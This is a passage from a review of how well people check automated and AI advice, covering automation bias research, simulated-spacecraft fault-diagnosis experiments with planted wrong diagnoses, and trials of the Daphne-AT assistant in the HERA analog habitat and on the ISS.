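If half the cases in a test with planted errors are wrong, the validators will soon become suspicious and score better than they do in everyday work. Planted errors should therefore be unannounced and about as rare as natural ones, which makes the test long.

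Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also warned that if failures were made artificially common, operators would stop trusting the computer. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers ran processes by fixed rules. The central irony is that designers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task", because designers may have brought in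 the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions.

Limits on attention also make a human check less likely to catch an error. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

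The half-hour limit applies most directly to a human on the loop, because a human in the loop is prompted each time. That is an advantage of approval over supervision, but the prompt only guarantees a response. An approver can still sign plans without examining them, the way an operator copies numbers.

Skill also fades without use. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has only watched the automation lacks that feel for the process when the automation fails, and may have lost the ability to diagnose the fault. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training.

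Gan and Gan turned this into a simulation of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With a very good automated checker, the organisation caught 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent with a weaker one, but it stopped paying for routine practice. When the good checker first broke down, the staff caught 21.5 percent of errors by themselves, compared with 75 percent for staff who had worked with the weaker checker. These figures are simulated, and the closest real evidence they found is from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. That study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

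### Attention and deference

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, so a validator may look at the right display and still not process what it shows.

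They found that both experts and beginners are susceptible to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, which is another reason not to treat two people looking at one screen as independent checks.

Heavy workload can't fully explain automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review of medical studies that found the bias even among people with a single task. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not consult evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

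In the model, weak automation bias lowers the probability that the validator examines the evidence, and strong automation bias lowers the probability that the validator acts on it. Better displays and more time therefore help much more against weak bias than against strong bias, because a validator with strong bias has already examined the evidence and decided to trust the computer instead.

Jovchevski and colleagues introduce the problem with a 1992 flight-simulator study that could involve either form. An automated checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. Some people make the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Teaching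 validators simply to distrust machines would therefore replace commission errors with needless refusals.

### Whether a weak check is worth having

The best argument for routine approval is that even a poor check sometimes stops a very damaging error. In the worked example, the validator examines 400 recommendations and wrongly refuses about 5. Suppose that each wrongful refusal is as burdensome as 20 examinations. The total burden then equals about 500 examinations, and the check stops 2.8 errors, so it is worthwhile if an average error would be more burdensome than about 180 examinations. An error that loses a spacecraft is far worse than that. The argument fails if the validator approves every recommendation, because the check then stops no errors.

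A check may also make engineers more careful if they know that a reviewer will read much of the planner's output and that they will have to explain each recommendation the reviewer rightly refuses. But they may also test less because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes. If the reviewer catches 28 percent of errors, and less testing raises the number of errors from 10 to 14 per 1,000 recommendations, about 10 still get through, as many as with the original planner and no check.

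Approval also makes someone accountable, and a person who must answer for a decision may examine it more closely. But Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

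Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automation shut the reactor down correctly, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps the automation had started. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had put off dealing with a known fault and the control room gave its operators false information.

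Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had the power to override the automation but not the information to use that power well, and they turned off a machine that was acting correctly. Elish chose famous accidents, so the argument shows how an operator can end up with the blame but not how often this happens.

The worked example suggests a fairer way to divide responsibility. About 6 of the roughly 7 errors that pass are in recommendations that the validator never examined. If the schedule left time to examine only 40 percent of the recommendations, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever wrote the schedule. Similarly, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

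Accountability may therefore do more good when it falls on the organisation, which controls the time, staffing and training. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that bore the full cost of its errors kept enough skill to catch 50 percent of them when its checker failed, compared with 23 percent for one that bore 30 percent of the cost. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that good output doesn't show outsiders whether a company still has people able to step in, and that the company can prove it only by promising to pay heavily if the work fails. The argument is theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this as a purpose of a penalty clause.

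### Standards for effective oversight

The European Union's AI Act has a gap much like the one in NASA's override rule. It requires that competent people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how to keep them competent once the AI does the routine work.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a general framework in which AI oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their account, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. They warn that a poorly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

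The framework also separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then change the system. This division suits space missions because an engineer can estimate how often the team catches errors by studying a year of plans that includes some planted errors, which a controller can't do from approving one plan.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out long series of steps and ask their users for permission along the way. After many requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points, and organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise their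 own fatigue.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), a position paper, extends Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation, and argues that any of them can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. For instance, an additional confirmation step slows every decision and may become something people click through without checking. A mission could test for this by planting errors before and after it introduces the step, and comparing both the detection rate and the number of good plans refused.

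## Laboratory experiments on a simulated spacecraft

The most direct way to measure how well people check advice is to plant errors in it, and psychologists have done this with people running a simulated spacecraft cabin. An automated aid diagnoses each fault in the cabin's air supply, and participants can compare the diagnosis with the raw readings before accepting it. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gives a wrong one, and the experimenters count how many participants accept it. Most of these aids work from a short, fixed list of known faults, so the results apply most directly to conventional automation.

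### Running the cabin

The simulation began as the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), which Hockey and colleagues built in the 1990s to study how stress affects complex work. A later version, AutoCAMS, includes the automated aid. Software keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until something breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version with nine possible faults, including a leaking valve, a blocked valve and a defective sensor.

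When a fault occurs, a master alarm lights up and the aid names a cause. The participant then orders a repair, which may or may not match the diagnosis. The repair takes 60 seconds, so a participant who chose the wrong one finds out in about a minute, when the alarm stays red. They also have to control the faulty system by hand until the right repair is done.

Participants also have two other tasks that take some of their attention. They must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click as fast as they can on an icon that appears about twice a minute. The experimenters present the clicking task as a check of the radio link.

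The raw readings stay hidden until someone clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its value for ten seconds. The computer logs each click, so researchers can see which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

### Measuring a check

For every fault, the researchers worked out what a person must look at to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults need two readings and the middling ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two interventions in the system, because two different faults look the same until someone tries the controls. The measure of checking is a simple fraction:

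verification score = necessary checks made ÷ necessary checks

The score covers only the time between the alarm and the first repair order. Someone who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 75 percent, even if the fourth is the one that contradicts the aid. The researchers also counted a wider set of readings that were relevant but not essential.

In the first of two experiments in the 2012 paper, the score averaged 93.5 percent while the aid was giving correct advice, and it did not fall over two hours. Participants opened fewer of the merely relevant readings as time went on, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. The score varied more with the difficulty of the fault than with time, from 97.6 percent for the simplest faults to 91.1 percent for the hardest.

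On these figures, the students look like conscientious validators. But the log only proves that a value was on the screen.

### The first wrong diagnosis

The experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis, so every aided group had a human in the loop. All the students trained for several hours and passed a test on the system. The experimenters told the aided groups that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

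The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis and 24 (57 percent) detected the error. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis would probably have diagnosed the fault correctly without the aid.

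Students in the experiment almost never refused good advice. When the aid was right, their first repair order was correct nearly 100 percent of the time.

The students were still better off with the aid. Those without one misdiagnosed about 9 percent of the 19 faults over the same period, or about 1.7 wrong repairs per person, compared with about 0.4 for those with an aid. If nothing else changed, the aid would have to be wrong on about one fault in five before it did more harm than good. In practice, people would probably notice an aid that bad and start to distrust it. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although a wrong repair on a real spacecraft could be far more dangerous than a slow one.

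### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 7 had skipped a necessary check.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students missed the error because they looked at the readings without processing what they saw.

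They tested the idea in a second experiment, with 88 engineering students and the most automated of the three aids. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

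Eleven of the 88 participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The remaining student knew about all the contradictory evidence, followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

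Six students did not fully examine the evidence, four examined it but did not notice what it showed, and one noticed but did not act. In this task, people seem rarely to defer to a machine after seeing that the evidence contradicts it, although 11 cases are too few to say how rarely.

Inattention is a more likely explanation for these answers than poor memory. A student could have seen the low flow and then misremembered it, which might explain some of the answers, but the questions came immediately after the decision, and only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings. Inattention would also fit the view that automation bias is largely a matter of attention.

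A log of completed checks is therefore weak evidence that a validator is checking properly. In the first experiment, 11 students looked at everything and still got it wrong. A mission that required controllers to open four displays before approving a plan would have logged a complete check for each of those students.

### Experience of failure as training

Warning the students that the aid could fail was not enough for many of them, so the Berlin researchers also tried letting people experience failures. In a 2008 study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for ignoring instructions. For half of the students, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. For the other half, it worked perfectly, and the researchers only told them that it might fail.

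In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis. The first time it missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only received a warning made an omission error, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. By the second miss, the rates were similar, at 22 and 18 percent, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss.

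Neither group had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses. All the students had already seen it miss two faults, yet 17 of 23 (about 74 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis of the next one, with almost no difference between the groups.

The students had opened only about 60 percent of the relevant readings. During the first nine faults, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it. About a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, so skipped checks explain most of the errors in this experiment.

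When the Berlin researchers instead put wrong diagnoses into the training, the trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the cabin more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the rest. In one experiment on this kind of training, also with 24 participants, 21 percent followed a wrong diagnosis. A crew that has practised only with missed alarms may therefore be poorly prepared for a false diagnosis.

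The experiment with 88 students gives the best measure of how an earlier wrong diagnosis affects whether people follow a later one. All the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and half had also received one at the start. At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference is large, but it amounts to seven people.

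The number of correct diagnoses students saw before the wrong one made no clear difference. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. A range of 5 to 20 may be too narrow to show the loss of suspicion that signal detection theory predicts. Real controllers may see hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

Students who saw the aid fail early rated it as much less trustworthy. Their ratings gradually rose again as it kept working, but they still checked about 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for students who had not seen a failure. The session lasted only about two hours, so the experiment does not show whether one bad diagnosis in training would still make an astronaut careful a year later.

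Telling people to be careful seems to achieve much less. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave some participants in a simulated process control task instructions meant to make them feel more engaged and accountable than the others. When the aid first failed, diagnosis got significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Reminding controllers of their responsibility may therefore do little to improve validation.

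### Tired validators

The Berlin group used AutoCAMS to study the effects of sleep loss. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, so half of the students received it during the day and the other half at night.

In the daytime, 7 of 16 students followed it, compared with only 1 of 16 at night. The tired students had become more careful. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings at night, up from 92 percent by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis.

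The sleep-deprived participants may have known they were tired and tried to compensate, or checking may have helped them stay awake. Either way, they responded more slowly to the radio-link icon, reported more effort, and had more trouble returning to manual work if their aid had been carrying out the repairs. One night awake in a quiet laboratory is very different from weeks of poor sleep on a spacecraft. The result gives reason to doubt that fatigue always makes automation bias worse, but it doesn't justify relying on tired validators.

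In the daytime group, all nine students who caught the error had opened every necessary reading for that fault, while the seven who missed it had opened an average of 62 percent of those readings.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | With or without missed alarms in training | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | First failure, three kinds of aid | 18 of 42 (43%) |
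| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | First failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Earlier wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Sleep experiment | Daytime | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Sleep experiment | After more than 20 hours awake | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The proportion of participants who followed the aid ranges from 5 to 74 percent across the experiments, even though the task was nearly the same and the participants had similar backgrounds. No single figure should therefore be taken as the detection rate of human validators. The experiments are more useful for showing what changes the rate, and the best-supported influence is previous experience of the same kind of failure.

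### Whether more automation makes people understand less

Many researchers expect people to lose track of a system as machines take over more of the work. The psychologist Wickens calls this the lumberjack analogy, and summed it up in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". Automation helps while it is right, but its failures do more harm when it has taken over more of the work.

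*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) describes an early experiment with the simulated cabin, using an expert system that reasoned from a model of the air supply. At the lowest level of automation, the system offered a guide to finding faults. At the medium level, it gave a diagnosis and recommended a recovery. At the highest level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

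In 10 percent of the trials, the expert system failed completely and participants had to manage alone. They took longer to identify faults, and the slowdown was worse at the medium level than at the highest. A possible explanation, based on records of what participants looked at, is that those who did not have to carry out the recovery while the system was working used the spare time to examine the fault, so they understood it better.

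Manzey and colleagues question this reading. In the earlier experiment, the most automated version gave participants a fixed interval in which to veto its plan, so, unlike at the other levels, they gained nothing by deciding quickly. Strong practice effects also made the results hard to interpret.

In the researchers' own first experiment, which had no fixed interval, students with the most automated aid identified faults in about 21 seconds, versus about 28 for the other aided groups. They saved some of that time by checking less. On the hardest faults, they tended to open the readings but skip the interventions needed to tell two faults apart.

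People can use the spare time to check or to finish early. If the participants in 2002 examined faults more closely because the interval was fixed, designers could make the machine wait for a minimum time before it accepts an approval. That would need a separate test, because people can also spend the wait doing something else.

The effect on skill depended on what the aid had taken over. At the end of the 2012 experiment the researchers removed the aids, and all three aided groups could still diagnose faults at least as well as at the start. But the group whose aid had carried out the repairs had not improved at keeping oxygen within limits by hand, while the other two had. The students in that group had kept practising diagnosis, at least when they checked the aid, but had stopped practising control.

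The lumberjack analogy has better support when the advice is wrong than when it disappears. Manzey and colleagues recount a 2001 simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the aid that also recommended a response.

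The cabin experiment did not show this pattern. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of 14 students who had only a diagnosis, 7 of 14 who also had a list of actions, and 5 of 14 whose aid carried out the actions. But groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. For example, 5 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate between about 13 and 65 percent.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different failures. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated them in another simulation of environmental process control. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group lost it without warning and another received wrong advice. Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than losing the aid, which at least alerts a person to look for the fault.

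Lorenz and colleagues studied the milder of these failures, so their result is a poor guide to validation. It suggests that operators can remain able to take over when a highly automated system goes silent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a plausible but false diagnosis.

### What the display contributes

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that more automation could improve people's understanding of faults only if the interface let them gather information efficiently. A companion paper by Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*, reported that an integrated display improved both how people gathered information and the decisions they made.

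AutoCAMS makes checking more laborious than it needs to be, because each reading takes a click to open and disappears after ten seconds. This is useful for research, but a control room that kept the necessary readings in view would remove one reason for skipping them. It would help less with the students who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction. They might have benefited more from seeing the value implied by the diagnosis next to the actual one, where a normal flow beside a low flow would be hard to overlook.

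Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when it is less confident. This would help a validator decide which advice to check most carefully, provided the aid's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Wrong advice given with high confidence would still pass the check, and might pass more easily.

### Wrong advice from AI

A recent experiment in a simulated chemical plant suggests that the problem persists with newer tools. In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, Ung (2025) studied alarm floods, in which one fault sets off more alarms than operators can handle, typically more than ten in ten minutes. Twenty participants used what the thesis describes as an AI-based diagnostic tool, which gave either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis.

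When the tool in Ung's experiment was wrong, participants reported trusting it less, but 85 percent still followed it. They also took longer to respond and had a poorer understanding of what was happening in the plant. In the AutoCAMS experiment, by contrast, people kept checking carefully even as their trust recovered. Asking validators how much they trust a system is evidently a bad way to find out whether they will catch its errors.

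The 85 percent figure is higher than any in the cabin experiments, but this doesn't show that people defer more to AI than to older automation. The plant was different, and a flood of alarms leaves little attention for checking. With only 20 participants, the true rate could also be as low as about 62 percent.

In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, another 20 participants handled one easy fault and one difficult fault, with and without diagnostic support. The tool improved their awareness of the situation only in the difficult case, where the alarms did not point clearly to a cause. Eye tracking showed that participants using the tool spent less time looking at the list of alarms and more at the plant's main performance indicators. The tool was more useful for the fault that participants were less able to diagnose themselves, but they would also find it harder to recognise a wrong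 diagnosis in that case.

The tool in that earlier experiment was a "Wizard of Oz" system, whose behaviour the experimenters simulated. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to advice, but it cannot show what mistakes a real learned system would make. AutoCAMS has the same limitation. Its planted error clearly contradicted the readings, but a learned system might also be wrong when the readings are ambiguous.

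Language models can also explain their advice persuasively. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language could worsen automation bias by conveying more confidence than the advice deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly. An explanation could also help a validator check a diagnosis by naming the readings the diagnosis depends on.

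### Students, short sessions and single errors

The AutoCAMS participants were engineering students, mostly men in their twenties, with a day or two of training, whereas astronauts and flight controllers train for years. Expertise probably helps, but evidence from medicine suggests that it would not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

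AutoCAMS participants usually faced one wrong diagnosis, or two at most, so the experiments allow estimates of how a group behaves but not of how reliable any individual is. Errors were also far more common than they should be on a mission. Even in the longest run of the experiment with 88 students, one diagnosis in 21 was wrong for participants encountering their first failure.

The students also worked alone. In a control room, a colleague might question the diagnosis, or accept it for the same reason the students did. The stakes were also low, because a wrong repair meant only a lost minute and some extra work. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but the experiments give no estimate of how much.

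## Tests and surveys with astronauts and analog crews

Several groups have tested machine advisers with working professionals, in conditions closer to a mission than a student laboratory. Most trials took place in analog missions, in which a crew on Earth lives in a confined or remote habitat, though NASA ran one on the ISS. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the software helped crews work faster, reduced their workload and made them less dependent on the ground. The fullest results are for Daphne-AT, an assistant that diagnoses faults in life-support equipment. It clearly helped students but did not significantly speed up professionals.

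### How Daphne reaches a diagnosis

Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University began work on Daphne, a virtual assistant, in 2018. It covers the equipment that keeps a cabin's air breathable, such as the unit that removes carbon dioxide. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes its two sources of information, which are a live feed of readings from a simulated habitat and a knowledge graph, a database that links components to their possible faults and the procedures for fixing them. The graph has several hundred entries and links, drawn largely from procedures NASA already used in the habitat.

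Daphne alerts the crew when a reading moves outside its normal range. It then compares the pattern of abnormal readings with the stored signature of each known fault. For example, high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity together can indicate that the carbon dioxide removal unit has failed. Daphne shows the likely cause and the matching procedure, and the crew carries out the repair.

Daphne counts as AI here because it diagnoses, but it works more like an older expert system than a chatbot. Selva explained in an August 2025 interview (TWiT, *This Week in Space 175 Transcript*, 2025) that many of its answers come from looking things up in the graph, which helps limit invented answers. A language model now handles the conversation, replacing templates that could answer only pre-programmed questions. A crew member can check such a diagnosis by comparing the fault's stored signature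 with the readings, much as a controller checks a fixed rule.

The first version of Daphne could not use the crew's own observations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by inspecting the filter, but had no way to enter the result into Daphne. The group therefore started on a version that would request the inspection and update its diagnosis afterwards. This would also improve validation, because inspecting the filter provides evidence that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

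In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) propose sending a mobile robot to collect evidence from places the crew can't safely go. One of their two scenarios is based on a false ammonia alarm that occurred on the ISS. In that scenario, suspected contamination restricts where the crew can go. In their design, an AI agent keeps track of the competing explanations and the evidence for each, while separate software handles safety-critical control.

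### Clear benefits in the laboratory

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the first version with 12 people, whose average age was about 25. In a virtual model of the habitat, they had five faults to resolve in each of two sessions, one with Daphne and one without. On average they resolved 4.1 faults with Daphne and 2.7 without, and they took less time with it. Their workload, on a NASA questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, was 45.5 with Daphne and 66.0 without. More than 70 percent considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

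The effect on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what may happen next, was less clear. The average score rose from 4.41 to 5.19, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). In the group's later journal paper, overall awareness did not change significantly, although participants' ratings of their own understanding improved. Awareness matters more than speed for validation, because people who work faster without understanding the system better are no more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

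Even with Daphne, participants failed to resolve almost one fault in five. Selva told TWiT that Daphne nearly always gave the right answer in these experiments, so many of the failures probably happened after the diagnosis, when participants made mistakes in the repair procedure or ran out of time.

### Mixed results with experienced crews

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days. In the first Daphne mission there, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six fault scenarios, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex scenarios, again using Daphne for half.

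Before the campaign started, the group found that Daphne's speech recognition was much less accurate in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Early testing also showed that people handling hardware needed to talk to Daphne without using their hands. The group dropped the natural-language interface for that campaign.

According to Texas A&M Engineering, Daphne had no significant effect on how long the HERA participants took to resolve faults. Several conditions differed from the laboratory at once:

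| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Graduate students | Engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals |
| Time to get used to Daphne | About two hours | Up to 45 days |
| Help available without Daphne | A manual of about 10 pages | A one-page emergency chart |
| Effect of Daphne | More faults resolved, in less time | No significant effect on time |

Selva suspects that the emergency chart explains much of the difference. The chart, which HERA adapted from ISS operations, matches patterns of readings to faults and procedures, so it provides the most useful part of Daphne's knowledge graph on paper. In the laboratory, people without Daphne had to find the same information in a manual, so the experiment compared Daphne with a slower alternative than a real crew would have.

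Training and experience may also have mattered. The professionals had weeks to learn the equipment and practised on a limited set of faults, so they may have learned to recognise some of them without help. The group could separate the two explanations by giving students the one-page chart. If Daphne no longer helped the students, the chart would probably explain the HERA result. If it still helped them, experience would be the better explanation.

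The result was also non-significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, or 32 people, while the group's published trust scores cover 16 people in four missions.

Selva thinks an assistant like Daphne will be most useful for complex or unknown faults, where a chart does not give the answer. This is plausible and fits Ung's results with difficult faults in a simulated chemical plant. But Daphne diagnoses by matching known signatures, so it helps least when a fault is new. The researchers made some scenarios harder by having one failure cause another or by combining two failures. These scenarios test whether a crew can untangle several problems, and they are easier to simulate than a fault nobody has described.

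HERA also can't reproduce the danger of a real fault. The researchers can change the carbon dioxide reading on a display but not the level in the air, and the crew know this. Professionals in a habitat for 45 days are better stand-ins for astronauts than students are, but neither group's lives depended on whether they trusted a machine.

### Trust in Daphne

The researchers measured trust with a standard questionnaire on automation. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports an average score of 30.67 for the students in the laboratory. For the professionals in HERA, the average was 25.95 after they worked alone and 30.60 after they worked as a crew. The professionals working alone seem to have trusted Daphne less than the students did, but the 4.7-point difference has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance. Selva likewise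 told TWiT that the two groups did not differ significantly in trust.

The higher score after group work is also hard to interpret. Crews may trust a machine more when they judge it together, perhaps because each person assumes someone else has checked. But the group sessions came in the second phase of the study, when people had spent more time with an assistant that was nearly always right.

Selva noticed that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant than others to use Daphne. At least one of them was also the mission commander and felt responsible for the outcome. The observation concerns very few people, and reluctance alone doesn't make someone a good validator, because a pilot who ignored Daphne would avoid its wrong diagnoses but also miss its correct ones.

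### Adding wrong diagnoses

The researchers did not vary Daphne's accuracy in the first laboratory experiment or in HERA, so neither study can show how often people catch its errors. A crew member who accepted every diagnosis without checking it would have done very well.

In a later laboratory study, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), the group assigned each of 30 people to an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in two sessions, and the agent explained its recommendations in only one. The agent's accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence. Their checking was evidently imperfect, because accuracy would not have affected performance if they had caught and corrected every wrong diagnosis without losing time.

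Accuracy had no significant effect on trust. This seems to conflict with Selva's remark to TWiT that, in studies with varied accuracy, people's trust rose and fell as Daphne got things right or wrong. Both can be true if each person reacts to errors but people start with very different levels of trust, which would make the effect hard to see in the averages of groups of about ten. Explanations raised trust, performance, awareness and confidence. Mission planners should be careful with that result, because an explanation that makes people trust an inaccurate agent more could do harm.

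The study measured performance by how many faults people diagnosed correctly and how long they took. People can get the same number right while validating the agent's advice very differently. Suppose an agent gives 6 right diagnoses and 4 wrong ones. A person who accepts all 10 gets 6 right, with a detection rate of zero. Another person rejects all 4 wrong diagnoses, a detection rate of 100%, but finds the true cause in only 2 of those cases. That person also rejects 2 of the right diagnoses and replaces them with wrong ones, so the total is again 6.

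In another experiment, Selva's group compared two ways of explaining uncertain diagnoses (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*). The basic explanation described the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, while the advanced one gave numbers and a detailed justification. People did significantly worse when uncertainty was high, but the advanced explanation was particularly helpful then. Explanations may therefore be worth the reading time mainly for doubtful diagnoses. The group also found that too much information on the display could overload people.

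### Seven months on the space station

NASA has also tried handing work from mission control to astronauts in orbit. For seven months, ISS crews managed a water-quality instrument called the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer and the station's laptops, called Station Support Computers, which ground teams normally look after. NASA chose these two systems as examples of what a future deep-space crew might have to run by itself. The laptops were a sensible place to start because they were not critical to the station's safety.

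The crews took over planning, monitoring and fault management, and they managed the equipment on 22 occasions. New software continuously processed data from both systems and advised the crews, who also had schematics, briefings on each system and data displays that astronauts do not normally see. Without those displays, astronauts would have had no way to check the software's advice before accepting or refusing it.

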